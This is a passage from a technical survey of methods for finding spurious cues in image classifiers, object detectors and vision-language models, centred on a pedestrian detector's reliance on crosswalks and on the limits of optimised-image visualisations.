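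Two years earlier, *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) had used the network's gradient to guide a diffusion model directly rather than through words. It adjusts the generator's starting noise and the numerical encoding of the prompt at every denoising step. Its version of diffusion adds no randomness after the start, so the noise and encodings determine the image, and the gradient can pass back through the whole process. In principle, this method can produce images that nobody would have thought to describe.

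It can also start from a real photograph. The program first finds the numbers that reproduce the photograph almost exactly, and then changes them to raise or lower a score, with a penalty for unwanted changes:

maximise s(x) − d(x, x₀)

Here x₀ is the original photograph, x is the edited one, s is the score, and d measures the difference between the two photographs. When the aim is to turn one object into another, d mainly measures changes to the background. When the aim is to see what a possibly spurious unit responds to, d mainly measures changes to the object, so the background is free to change.

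One such unit belonged to "fiddler crab". Raising its activation added sand around the crab in the photograph, and lowering it removed the sand. The crab itself hardly changed, yet the network's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed substantially. In another test, Augustin and colleagues raised a feature associated with "great white shark" in a picture of a fireboat. Only the surface of the water changed, but the network now classified the picture as a great white shark.

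They also searched for images on which two classifiers disagreed as much as possible, and found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified stone arch bridges as "steel arch bridge". They then found the same error in 14% of the real viaduct photographs in the ImageNet validation set. An auditor would want a figure like this for every suspected fault, because it measures how often the fault occurs in a known set of photographs.

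DiG-IN's edited photographs are more useful for suggesting a cue than for testing one. The network's gradient steers the edit, so the score is bound to change, and several things in the picture may change at once. To test whether sand affects the score, the auditor has to edit the sand with a tool that doesn't use the network's gradient.

### SAIA: an agent that proposes a cue and tests it

The crosswalk finding came from SAIA, an agent that Li and colleagues built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. An agent here is a language model that can run programs and act on the results. SAIA can score images with the network, retrieve the photographs that score highest, generate images from prompts, edit images by written instruction, and summarise what a set of images has in common. It works in rounds:

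1. Propose several cues that might affect the score.
2. Generate or edit images with and without each cue, and measure their scores.
3. Drop or revise cues that don't fit, and settle on a conclusion.
4. Have a separate copy of the language model write ten prompts that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All 20 contain the object, but only the first ten contain the cue.
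5. Generate the 20 images and measure their scores. If the two groups' averages are too close together, return to step 1 with the results.

In one run, SAIA first concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. In the check, images of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA changed its hypothesis to interaction with a child. Li and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds, but most runs stopped after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3 and took 10 to 20 minutes each.

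The researchers grade a conclusion with a predictiveness score. They generate ten images that should score high if the conclusion is correct and ten that should score low, divide the network's scores into high and low at a threshold, and count how many match the prediction. If eight of the first ten and seven of the second ten match, the predictiveness score is 15/20 = 75%. Random guessing would average 50%.

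A conclusion about which cue a detector relies on can predict its scores well and still be wrong. If every generated crosswalk scene also contains tall buildings and a traffic light, "the detector relies on city streets" and "the detector relies on crosswalks" will predict the scores equally well.

### The 130 models with planted faults

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models that they had built to rely on cues they chose, covering 18 kinds of reliance. They built each model by combining an existing object detector with a second network that checks for an attribute, rather than by training a network to depend on the cue. One model gives a bird its full score on a beach and a reduced score elsewhere. Others depend on an object's colour or material, the room it is in, or the age or gender of the person using it.

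The predictiveness score improved over successive rounds, whether the planted reliance was strong or weak. SAIA also did better than MAIA, an earlier agent that doesn't check its conclusions, even when the researchers ran MAIA ten times and kept the best result. The differences were smaller in a second test, in which GPT-4 compared SAIA's description and a rival's with the planted cue and chose SAIA's only about 60% of the time.

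These models are probably easier to diagnose than real detectors. Each contains a single, easily described rule, and the score changes sharply when the attribute is missing. A trained network may respond slightly to dozens of cues, some with no obvious name. However, an agent built on a current language model would probably do better than one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

#### Two cues at once

Li and colleagues also built ten models with two cues each. Five were AND models, which gave a full score only if both cues were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach. The other five were OR models, for which either cue was enough. SAIA found both cues in four of the five AND models but in only one of the five OR models. It found neither cue in three of the OR models. MAIA did not find both cues in any of the ten models.

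Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA often stops once it has found one cue. But OR models are also difficult for a more basic reason, which a driving example makes clear. Suppose that a detector's pedestrian score is

s = 0.4 + 0.4 × max(c, t)

where c is 1 if a crosswalk is in view and t is 1 if a traffic light is in view, and both are otherwise 0. At a junction with both, the score is 0.8. Removing the crosswalk leaves it at 0.8, and so does removing only the traffic light. An auditor who removes one cue at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the score drops to 0.4 when both are missing. Testing pairs solves this but takes many more images, since 20 candidate cues form 190 pairs.

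### Crosswalks and cyclists in YOLOv8

The detector behind the crosswalk finding was a version of YOLOv8 trained for driving. SAIA also concluded that this detector gave cyclists higher scores when they were at a 45-degree angle or seen from behind. The researchers checked both conclusions on generated images and on real ones that they selected for having or lacking the attribute. The average scores were:

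| Object and attribute | Generated: with | Generated: without | Real: with | Real: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, crosswalk | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Cyclist, favoured angle | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The scores differ in the expected direction in every case, but for pedestrians the difference is 0.21 on generated images and 0.42 on real ones. The detector could rely on crosswalks more in real images, or the people photographed away from crosswalks could have been farther from the camera or partly hidden. SAIA's scoring tool also returns the highest score in an image, which favours crowded scenes, and crosswalk scenes may well contain more people.

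The evidence about cyclists is weaker. The difference on generated images is only 0.03, so the conclusion depends mainly on the selected real images. A cyclist's angle is also part of how the cyclist looks, so it is not a spurious cue in the same sense as a crosswalk. It could still matter on the road, since a cyclist seen from the side may be about to cross the vehicle's path.

Li and colleagues do not report a miss rate for either finding. An average score of 0.07 suggests that the detector would miss many of those pedestrians at common thresholds, but the exact number can't be worked out from the average alone. They also don't report how often an empty crosswalk causes a false alarm, and they didn't test a vehicle that uses the detector. Their study provides good evidence that the detector responds to scenes with crosswalks, and some evidence that the same is true of real images, but it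 doesn't establish whether the stripes themselves cause errors.

### How a generator can create or hide a cue

Images generated from the prompts "a pedestrian on a crosswalk" and "a pedestrian on a road without a crosswalk" may differ in more than the crosswalk. Suppose a detector ignores crosswalks and scores nearby pedestrians at 0.8 and distant ones at 0.4. If the generator draws the pedestrian close up in 80% of the crosswalk scenes and 40% of the others, the average scores will be 0.72 and 0.56. The auditor will see a difference of 0.16 that is caused entirely by the pedestrians' distance.

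A generator can also hide a real cue. Suppose that stripes raise the score by 0.2, but the generator draws them in 75% of the images meant to have none, because it associates pedestrians with crosswalks. The measured difference is then only 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which the auditor might dismiss as noise.

Li and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when their image generator almost always drew a man in response to prompts for a person wearing a tie. To measure the effect, they tested SAIA on a tie detector deliberately made to rely on the presence of a man, and varied how often "a person" in a prompt was replaced with "a man" or "a woman". SAIA identified the reliance at every setting, but it needed more rounds when the generated images skewed towards men. The test was fairly lenient, because SAIA could still ask for a woman explicitly.

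In another test, the researchers replaced half of SAIA's prompts with blank ones, which produced unrelated images. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials, and often responded by editing a real photograph instead of generating a new image. Subtler faults, such as pedestrians who are consistently a little closer to the camera, are probably harder to detect.

The language model's own biases affect which cues get tested, because it must propose a cue before it can test it. SAIA was less predictive for models with unusual planted cues, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's priors.

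A language model can also add cues. Carnemolla and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people in their twenties, using photographs in which men were overrepresented. They planted only this gender imbalance, but DEXTER's report listed skin tone and facial features before it. Those two cues may be real, or they may come from the image generator or from what language models usually write about bias.

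Carnemolla and colleagues tested for bias from the generator by starting the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The search recovered, and the average count was about the same as before, so the starting word matters little. The test doesn't show what happens when the generator itself associates two things, because every image in the search then has the same bias.

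#### Checking the images

One remedy is to check what each image contains. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tests vehicle detectors on generated aerial photographs. Its prompts covered scene types, seasons and weather evenly, but the generator didn't always follow them, so the images were unevenly distributed. The researchers had a language model identify the attributes in every image, then edited images to fill the gaps.

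They used several general-purpose vision-language models to propose boxes around the vehicles, and people accepted or rejected each one. They did not use existing detectors because those might share the faults of the detectors under test.

Checks like these cover only the attributes on the list, and an audit's results can also depend on its tools. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that two networks of similar accuracy differed greatly in their reliance on spurious features, but warns that errors in its image generator or segmentation tool could cause the method to misclassify a feature as relevant or spurious.

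A simulator offers more control because it can render the same scene twice with only one object changed. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses the driving simulator CARLA because no existing dataset offered traffic images that were identical except for one concept. However, rendered streets look less like real ones.

### Edited images for driving models

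An end-to-end driving network may have no pedestrian score, so an auditor can edit the camera image and see how the planned path changes. Two studies from autumn 2026 do this with real recordings.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly released driving networks. They removed a pedestrian from each recorded image and filled the gap with background. In a separate version, they kept the pedestrian but darkened the image to resemble night. An independent detector found the pedestrian in 100% of the originals, 8.5% of the images with the pedestrian removed and 89.9% of the darkened ones. As a further control, they pasted filled-in patches onto empty road. These patches moved the planned path only 5 to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did, so most of the measured effect was not a by-product of the editing.

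The networks responded very little to the pedestrians. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where that person would be. Showing the pedestrian shifted the path and increased the average clearance, each by at least half a metre, in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). Darkening the image moved every network's path further, on average, than removing the pedestrian did.

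Careful drivers slow down at night, but three of the six networks planned to drive faster in the darkened images, one of them by 37%. Yang and colleagues ran only offline tests, and some of the networks were working with unfamiliar cameras or locations, so the 1.9% is not an estimate of how often these networks would avoid a pedestrian in traffic.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of edit as well. For each of 1,000 recorded scenes, an object detector lists what is present, a language model proposes at most one edit from a fixed list, and an image editor makes it. The researchers then run the driving network on the original and edited images, keeping the vehicle's past motion and intended route the same.

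This produced 615 edited images, including 193 with a green light changed to red and 145 with an added pedestrian. In one example, the red light changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop.

Gagvani and colleagues also looked for features inside the network that respond to these edits, then raised each feature directly to see whether the vehicle would brake more. The direction of the change matched in 61% of cases, and the correlation was weak (0.17), so a feature that responds to a pedestrian in the image often has little effect on braking. The image explained only 14% of the variation in these features, compared with 26% for the intended route and 24% for past motion. Image edits cannot correct a network's excessive reliance on the vehicle's recent speed, although comparing edits at several speeds might reveal it.

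Some edits went wrong. In one, the image editor added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted several parked cars. If the planned path had changed, nobody could have told whether the sign or the missing cars caused it. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect edits can lead to wrong conclusions about what a feature responds to.

Neither study tests for reliance on crosswalks, and the second could easily hide it. Its fixed list of edits includes traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians, but not crosswalks. The language model must also propose edits that suit the scene, and the researchers' example is to add pedestrians only where a crosswalk is visible. This rule makes the images more plausible, but it also reproduces the association between pedestrians and crosswalks. To test for crosswalk reliance, an auditor needs images of pedestrians where no crosswalk is visible.

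## What makes a cue spurious, and when it causes errors

SAIA found that a pedestrian detector gives higher scores when a crosswalk is in view. Whether this is a fault depends on how many of the following statements are true:

- The crosswalk correlates with the class. Pedestrians are near crosswalks more often than elsewhere, which is a fact about streets and photographs, not about any network.
- The network responds to the crosswalk in at least some images.
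- The network relies on the crosswalk in ordinary photographs.
- The crosswalk causes errors, which the detector would not have made if only the stripes had been different.

Correlation can be measured without looking at the network under study. Zlotnikov and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

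NPMI = log[p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))] / −log p(a,b)

The normalized pointwise mutual information between two objects runs from −1 (never together) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). If 20% of images contain a pedestrian, 10% contain a crosswalk and 8% contain both, the value is log 4 / log 12.5 ≈ 0.55. This value depends only on the images, so it would be the same for a detector that ignores crosswalks completely.

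Researchers disagree about where on this list "spurious" starts to apply. By Singla and Feizi's definition, a crosswalk is a spurious cue for every pedestrian detector, even one that ignores it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin et al., 2022) reserves the word for a correlated feature that the classifier has learned, and calls the feature harmful if it can make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. By that definition, a crosswalk is harmful only if the detector reports a pedestrian on an empty one, so the definition doesn't cover pedestrians the detector misses because there is no crosswalk.

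### Labelling a network's units by hand

Singla and Feizi built Salient ImageNet in 2021 as an early attempt to find spurious cues without guessing them beforehand. It uses an adversarially trained network, one trained on images that a program has altered to cause errors. The units of such networks tend to respond to patterns people can recognise.

For each of 232 ImageNet classes, Singla and Feizi took the five units that contributed most to the class score, giving 1,160 class-unit pairs. Five paid workers judged each pair. They saw the five photographs that activated the unit most, heatmaps of the areas responsible, and copies that a program had altered to activate the unit more strongly. They decided whether the pattern that activated the unit was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer became the label. The altered copies helped when a heatmap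 was ambiguous. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires.

The workers labelled 160 of the 1,160 pairs as spurious, and these 160 came from 93 classes. They labelled all five units as spurious for each of the classes "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

These labels describe what the units respond to. To test whether networks rely on the same patterns, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the relevant areas of photographs and measured how much accuracy fell. An ordinary network recognised 95.4% of their pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on a spurious area, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core area, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious areas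 as from noise on core areas.

In the drake result, the noise makes the water speckled rather than removing it, and speckled water might resemble something else. The network could therefore lose accuracy even if it hadn't used the water as evidence for a duck.

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing unaltered photographs. They extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs among 5,000, in 357 classes. For each of those classes, they compared the ten test photographs with the strongest spurious cues to the ten with the weakest. Accuracy was 10 to 30% lower on the photographs with the weakest cues, depending on the network.

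In 15.7% of the classes, however, the networks did worse when the cue was present. Accuracy for "car wheel" was 54.2% lower in the photographs with the strongest cues, because the cue was the body of a car, which is a core feature for several other classes. Some of these errors are debatable, since many of the photographs show two objects but have only one label. Still, almost two-thirds of the spurious features were core features for another class, so a cue that helps with one object can cause errors with another.

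Moayeri and colleagues also found that the effect of the cues varied about three times as much between classes as between networks. The training images seem to matter more than network design, so an auditor who finds a cue in one detector has good reason to test for it in others trained on the same images.

### Photographs that show only the cue

Neuhaus and colleagues objected that Salient ImageNet does not show whether its spurious features are harmful. They proposed the stricter test of finding real photographs that contain the cue but not the object and checking whether classifiers still predict the object.

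They also started with an adversarially trained network, but looked at combinations of units instead of single units. For each class, they used principal component analysis to find the combinations that vary most among its training photographs. They optimised an image for each of the top 128 combinations, starting from plain grey, and kept the ten images that gave the highest probability for the class. A person then looked at the optimised images, heatmaps and matching photographs, and marked a combination as spurious if all three mainly showed something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

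One of these was a bird feeder for the class "hummingbird". A feeder was visible in about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%. Four classifiers labelled photographs of feeders without birds as "hummingbird". They did so even when there were bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

For each of 100 features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs that showed the cue without the object. They measured how well a classifier separates these from photographs of the object, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a random photograph of the object gets a higher probability for the class than a random photograph of the cue alone. A classifier that ignores the cue should score close to 1. The network used for the search scored 0.63. In the main comparison, three ordinary networks trained only on the standard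 ImageNet classes scored between 0.80 and 0.88, and seven first trained on larger collections scored between 0.88 and 0.92.

Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers had already got it wrong, so these figures don't measure how often a feeder fools a classifier. The collection does show that the errors occur on real images, and it can be used to compare networks.

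ImageNet's test set can't reveal the hummingbird fault, because it has no class for feeders and so hardly any pictures of a feeder alone. Road recordings, by contrast, include many empty crosswalks, so false alarms there are relatively easy to notice in an ordinary test, without synthetic images. Failures to detect people away from crosswalks are easier to overlook, because the test set contains few people there.

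### Later results on vision-language models

The classifiers in those studies are now several generations old. Recent work mostly tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious cues behind the errors of such a model:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and collected its 11,225 wrong answers.
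2. GPT-4o itself judged which errors were due to a spurious cue and named the cue. This left 1,717.
3. People checked these and kept 194.
4. An image generator made ten images with the cue and ten without it for each question, with the same correct answer throughout. For example, the weather might be sunny in all 20, but only ten would include someone holding an umbrella.
5. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue than without it. This left 124.

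The last step is a good idea because it tests the suspected cue instead of trusting an explanation. But a 30-point difference is only three images out of ten. If a model's true accuracy were 60% on both sets, a difference that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time, and trying up to three models makes it more likely that at least one will show it, so some of the 124 cues may not be real. The paired images can also differ in more than the cue, because they are generated from two separate descriptions.

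Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. On the 124 original questions, the best answered 37.9% correctly, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On the generated images with the cue, accuracy ranged from 23% to 51%, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Scores fell below chance partly because the original questions were all selected from ones GPT-4o had got wrong. But models from other companies made many of the same mistakes.

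These errors all occur when a misleading cue is present, but Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, also measured what happens when a helpful cue is missing. They sorted photographs into four groups by whether the object and the cue were each present, then asked models whether the object was there. When a fire hydrant was present, Llama 3.2 recognised it in 96% of street scenes but only 83% of unusual settings, such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

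The table gives the averages for everyday photographs from COCO, a standard collection, with the recognition rates converted to misses:

| Model | Misses, cue present | Misses, cue absent | False alarms, cue present | False alarms, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.7% | 19.9% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 5.0% | 20.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 4.4% | 20.4% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.0% | 32.4% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
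| Qwen3.5 | 3.1% | 13.6% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Qwen3.5, a small model from February 2026, makes fewer errors than the others but follows the same pattern. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. Hosseini and colleagues considered up to 32 cues for each object and reported the one with the largest effect, so these results are close to worst cases. Because they sorted photographs instead of editing them, a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or darker than one on a street.

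Most of these methods need a task with right answers, so that there are errors to examine. *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for spurious correlations in vision-language models without such a task, and describes them in words. This could reveal associations that nobody thought to test, but without right answers it can't show that an association causes errors.

### Is it wrong to use a crosswalk?

A hummingbird feeder is poor evidence of a hummingbird, since most feeders are empty most of the time. A crosswalk is better evidence of a pedestrian, and an engineer might reasonably say that a detector ought to use it. The argument goes as follows:

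1. Camera images often leave doubt. A pedestrian may be distant, badly lit or half hidden behind a parked car.
2. People are more common at crosswalks than on other parts of the road.
3. When the image leaves doubt, the correct probability depends on how common people are in that kind of place.
4. A detector that uses the correct probability makes fewer errors in total than one that ignores part of the evidence.
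5. A detector should therefore give the same doubtful shape a higher score at a crosswalk than elsewhere.

The third premise follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by the strength of that evidence. Suppose a dim upright shape is four times as likely to appear where there is a person as where there isn't. If one in five places at a crosswalk contains a person, the shape raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. If only one in fifty places elsewhere contains a person, it raises the odds from 1:49 to 4:49, a probability of about 7.5%. With a threshold of 30%, the detector reports a person at the crosswalk but not elsewhere. An auditor would flag this as reliance on a spurious cue, even though both results follow correctly from the probabilities and the threshold.

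Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Contextual Reliability* that permanently dividing features into spurious and reliable is often unrealistic. Their example is the speed of a car in the next lane. An autonomous vehicle usually shouldn't copy it, because the other driver may be running a red light or slowing down to turn. But if that car brakes at a pedestrian crossing, there may be someone in front of it whom the autonomous vehicle can't see. They add that background is useful when an object is ambiguous or partly hidden, and that people use it too.

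*Escaping the SpuriVerse* offers some evidence that context helps. Yang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5 on images they had generated with misleading cues. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 78% on original questions with unfamiliar cues, but fell from 81% to 67% on ordinary questions. They suggest that models depend on such shortcuts for their usual performance. The generated images may also have contributed to the drop, since training on the original photographs left ordinary accuracy at 81%, although it raised accuracy on the unfamiliar cues only to 46%.

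#### The pedestrian who is not on a crosswalk

The usual reply is that a crosswalk is evidence of a pedestrian, but that minimizing total errors is the wrong goal for a vehicle. A detector can make fewer errors overall while making more of the errors that kill people. Ghosal and colleagues therefore judge a model by its average error in the worst combination of context and subgroup, rather than its average error across all cases.

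If missing a person is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should in principle report anything with a probability above 1/51, or about 2%, of being a person. That includes the dim shape away from the crosswalk, at 7.5%. But about twelve of every thirteen such reports would be false, and a vehicle that braked for all of them would also be dangerous. Developers therefore have to set the threshold higher, and the people the detector misses as a result are mostly those away from crosswalks.

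The probabilities may also be wrong for the place where the vehicle is driving. In a district with few crosswalks, there might be a person at one in ten places away from a crosswalk, instead of one in fifty. The probability that the dim shape is a person is then 31%, but a detector trained elsewhere will still give 7.5%. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defends the use of unstable features, but only if the model adapts them to each new setting. The simplest method it describes needs labelled examples from that setting, which a vehicle entering an unfamiliar district doesn't have.

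Errors caused by a missing crosswalk are likely to repeat because the crosswalk is missing from every frame, whereas a miss caused by a blurred frame may last only a moment.

*Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes a model that predicts whether people intend to cross, partly from nearby crosswalks, traffic lights and signs. In one scene with none of these objects, two people were waiting to cross, and the full model gave crossing a low score. A simpler version that did not use such objects got the scene right. This is one scene, and the task is prediction rather than detection, but it shows that adding legitimate context can cause a miss.

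Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about what "spurious" means. Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed the research literature in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found four standards researchers use to judge a correlation: whether it is relevant to the task, whether it holds for new data, whether a person would use it, and whether it does social or ethical harm. A crosswalk is relevant to detecting pedestrians, and human drivers look for people there. But it is an unreliable cue on streets where people cross elsewhere, and the resulting missed detections would harm people whose streets have no crosswalks.

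It seems more useful to ask which errors the cue causes than whether it is legitimate. The Bayesian argument justifies extra caution at a crosswalk, but not less caution elsewhere. Developers can add that caution safely by starting with a detector that ignores crosswalks, setting its threshold for the whole road, and lowering the threshold only near crosswalks. This causes more false alarms near crosswalks but leaves detection elsewhere unchanged. A network that learns the association from its training images has no such safeguard, because training can lower its scores away from crosswalks as easily as it raises them nearby.

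Ghosal and colleagues propose a more general remedy. People mark which features matter in a sample of training cases. One model learns from these marks to predict which features matter in each new case, and a second model learns to use only the relevant ones. On recorded traffic from Waymo, the method improved vehicle motion predictions by about 5%.

### Why optimised images reveal false alarms more directly than misses

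A false alarm is a high score for an object that isn't in the image. Activation maximisation searches for images with high scores, so if the optimised image for "pedestrian" shows stripes with nobody on them, that image is itself a false alarm, though perhaps one that no camera would ever record.

A miss occurs when an object is present but scores low, so a search for high scores moves away from misses. In the two-feature example, the optimised image contained strong person and crosswalk features, and the auditor has to infer that a dim person without the crosswalk might fall below the threshold. Patterns that lower the score are even harder to discover. If the detector gives lower scores to people in wheelchairs or behind umbrellas, the search leaves wheelchairs and umbrellas out of the image.

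An auditor could reverse the search and look for the lowest score, but the easiest way to lower a pedestrian score is to erase the pedestrian. The search therefore needs a separate check that a person is still visible. A search for false alarms needs the opposite check, as Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, demonstrate. Their program adjusts a generated image x to minimise

−log p(yes | x) − log(1 − d(x))

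where p(yes | x) is the probability that a vision-language model says it can see the object, and d(x) is the score that a separate detector gives the object. The first term rewards a false alarm, and the second stops the program from drawing the object. The program then searches a huge collection of web images for real photographs that resemble the result and cause the same error.

For the model PaliGemma, this method found about 222,000 photographs, compared with 99,000 when a language model suggested scenes that might cause false alarms. Some were hard to predict, such as beads that the model mistook for a leopard. In a sample of 3,800 photographs, 5.2% actually contained the object and another 7.8% were unclear, so the automatic check worked fairly well.

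Augustin and colleagues also tried a small search for misses, using suggested scenes without the optimisation. They report that the separate detector was less reliable for this search. There was also less to gain, because far fewer photographs contain a given object than lack it. A search for missed pedestrians would be harder still, because the checking detector may also miss the people the tested detector is most likely to miss, such as those who are small, dark or half hidden.

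This is a serious limitation, because object detectors seem mainly to miss objects when the usual context is lost. When Zlotnikov and colleagues changed the backgrounds, misses rose but false alarms per image fell by 33 to 61%. Their analysis also suggests that most of the missed objects had no usable box at all, rather than a box with a low score. Lowering the score threshold would not recover those objects, and an auditor who tracks the score of a particular box would have nothing to measure. The auditor has to start with images in which every person's position is known, change the surroundings, and count the people left without a box.

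## Whether an optimised image shows how the network treats real images

An optimised image for "pedestrian" may contain painted stripes even if stripes don't raise the pedestrian score in photographs, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built networks whose feature visualisations have nothing to do with how the networks process photographs. They also found that an ordinary network processes optimised images and photographs differently, and proved that one can infer very little about a function's other values from its peak.

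### A circuit that swaps the picture

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. To show that this is possible, they added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier. Suppose that the network has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. The circuit connects them to four new units:

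- E is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image, finished or unfinished.
- B = max(0, D − kE), where k is larger than any activation of D or F. B passes on the value of D when E is 0, and is zero when E is 1.
- C = max(0, F + kE − k). C passes on the value of F when E is 1, and is zero when E is 0.
- A = B + C, and A takes over F's role in the network.

With k = 100, a photograph of a feather might give D = 3 and F = 8. Since E = 1, B is max(0, 3 − 100) = 0 and C is max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8, so A is 8, the same as F. During a search for an optimised image, E = 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The gradient depends only on D, so the search for the image that most activates the "feather" unit A produces an image of a doughnut.

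The classifier's task is easy because the images in the search start as noise and never come to resemble photographs. It classified 99.5% of held-out test images correctly, and was just as accurate when the researchers switched off the random transformations in the search. They gave each class the visualisation of the class 100 places along by copying the circuit for every unit in the last layer. They also made a unit's visualisation look like the Mona Lisa by storing a picture in an extra filter. Shuffling the visualisations across the whole last layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%, and the drop came from the classifier's mistakes.

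### Units that photographs never activate

The second method needs no classifier and relies on the fact that optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts brain activity. An optimised image produced a predicted response in the brain's face area about four times as high as a photograph of a face did. The paper warns that the stronger response doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

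Geirhos and colleagues added "silent units" to one layer of ResNet-50. Each has a large negative bias, a constant that keeps its output at zero unless its input is extremely strong. No training photograph activates these units, but an optimised image does, and they then control the rest of the optimisation. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly the same visualisation, while the network's accuracy didn't change. Starting the optimisation from a photograph instead of noise gave the same result.

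The researchers acknowledge that a search stopping at a moderate activation might avoid this manipulation. EnergyDPS may have an advantage here because it can sample images at a range of scores. But someone who knew which method the auditor planned to use could adapt the manipulation to it.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Most networks contain no such circuit. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks have a similar problem by comparing the activations that different images produce in each layer of an unaltered Inception-V1. If an optimised image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats.

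They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations in two lists and ignores how large they are. If four units have activations of 9, 4, 1 and 0 for one image and 5, 3, 2 and 1 for another, the order is the same and the correlation is 1. Swapping the top two values in the second list lowers it to 0.8, and reversing that list gives −1.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because even photographs of cats and aeroplanes activate some of the same units. The researchers therefore rescaled the results in each layer:

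normalised similarity = (v − d) / (s − d)

The normalised similarity is (v − d) / (s − d), where v is the average correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, s is the average between photographs of the same class, and d is the average between photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means that the optimised image is as similar to the class's photographs as they are to each other, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are. For example, if v is 0.42, s is 0.50 and d is 0.40, the normalised similarity is 0.2.

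The result was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be acceptable, since they respond to edges and textures, but the mismatch continued into layers that are supposed to respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes photographs.

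The sample was small, with ten optimised images for each of ten classes. The researchers also compared only a fraction of the possible pairs of images, because a full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. But two other measures of similarity gave the same result, and so did a control for the possibility that any unfamiliar image would fail. The control used photographs from two other collections, one of which contained only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, these photographs were much more similar to others of their own class than the optimised images were to ImageNet photographs.

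An image could fail the check and still contain a cue that matters in photographs, because the correlation covers every unit in a layer and the image might activate most of them strangely. Passing proves even less in an audit for spurious cues. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network that learned about cows from pictures of cows on grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass without warning the auditor that the cow is irrelevant. A realistic picture of a pedestrian on a crosswalk could also pass, even if the unit responded only to the crosswalk.

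### What a peak leaves open

A better search might remove the mismatch in activations, but it would still return only the images with extreme scores. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well anyone could predict the scores of other images from those extremes. They assumed an ideal case in which the auditor has the exact images with the highest and lowest scores, and knows those scores, f_max and f_min. The auditor may use any rule to predict the score f(x) of a new image x.

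One rule is to predict the midpoint between f_min and f_max every time, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem is that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule and any function f, there is another function f′ of the same general type, with the same highest and lowest points, for which the rule is wrong at some image by at least

(f_max − f_min) / 2

The second theorem is that, unless the function is constant, no rule is guaranteed to predict even whether a score is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both theorems hold for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only rise or only fall.

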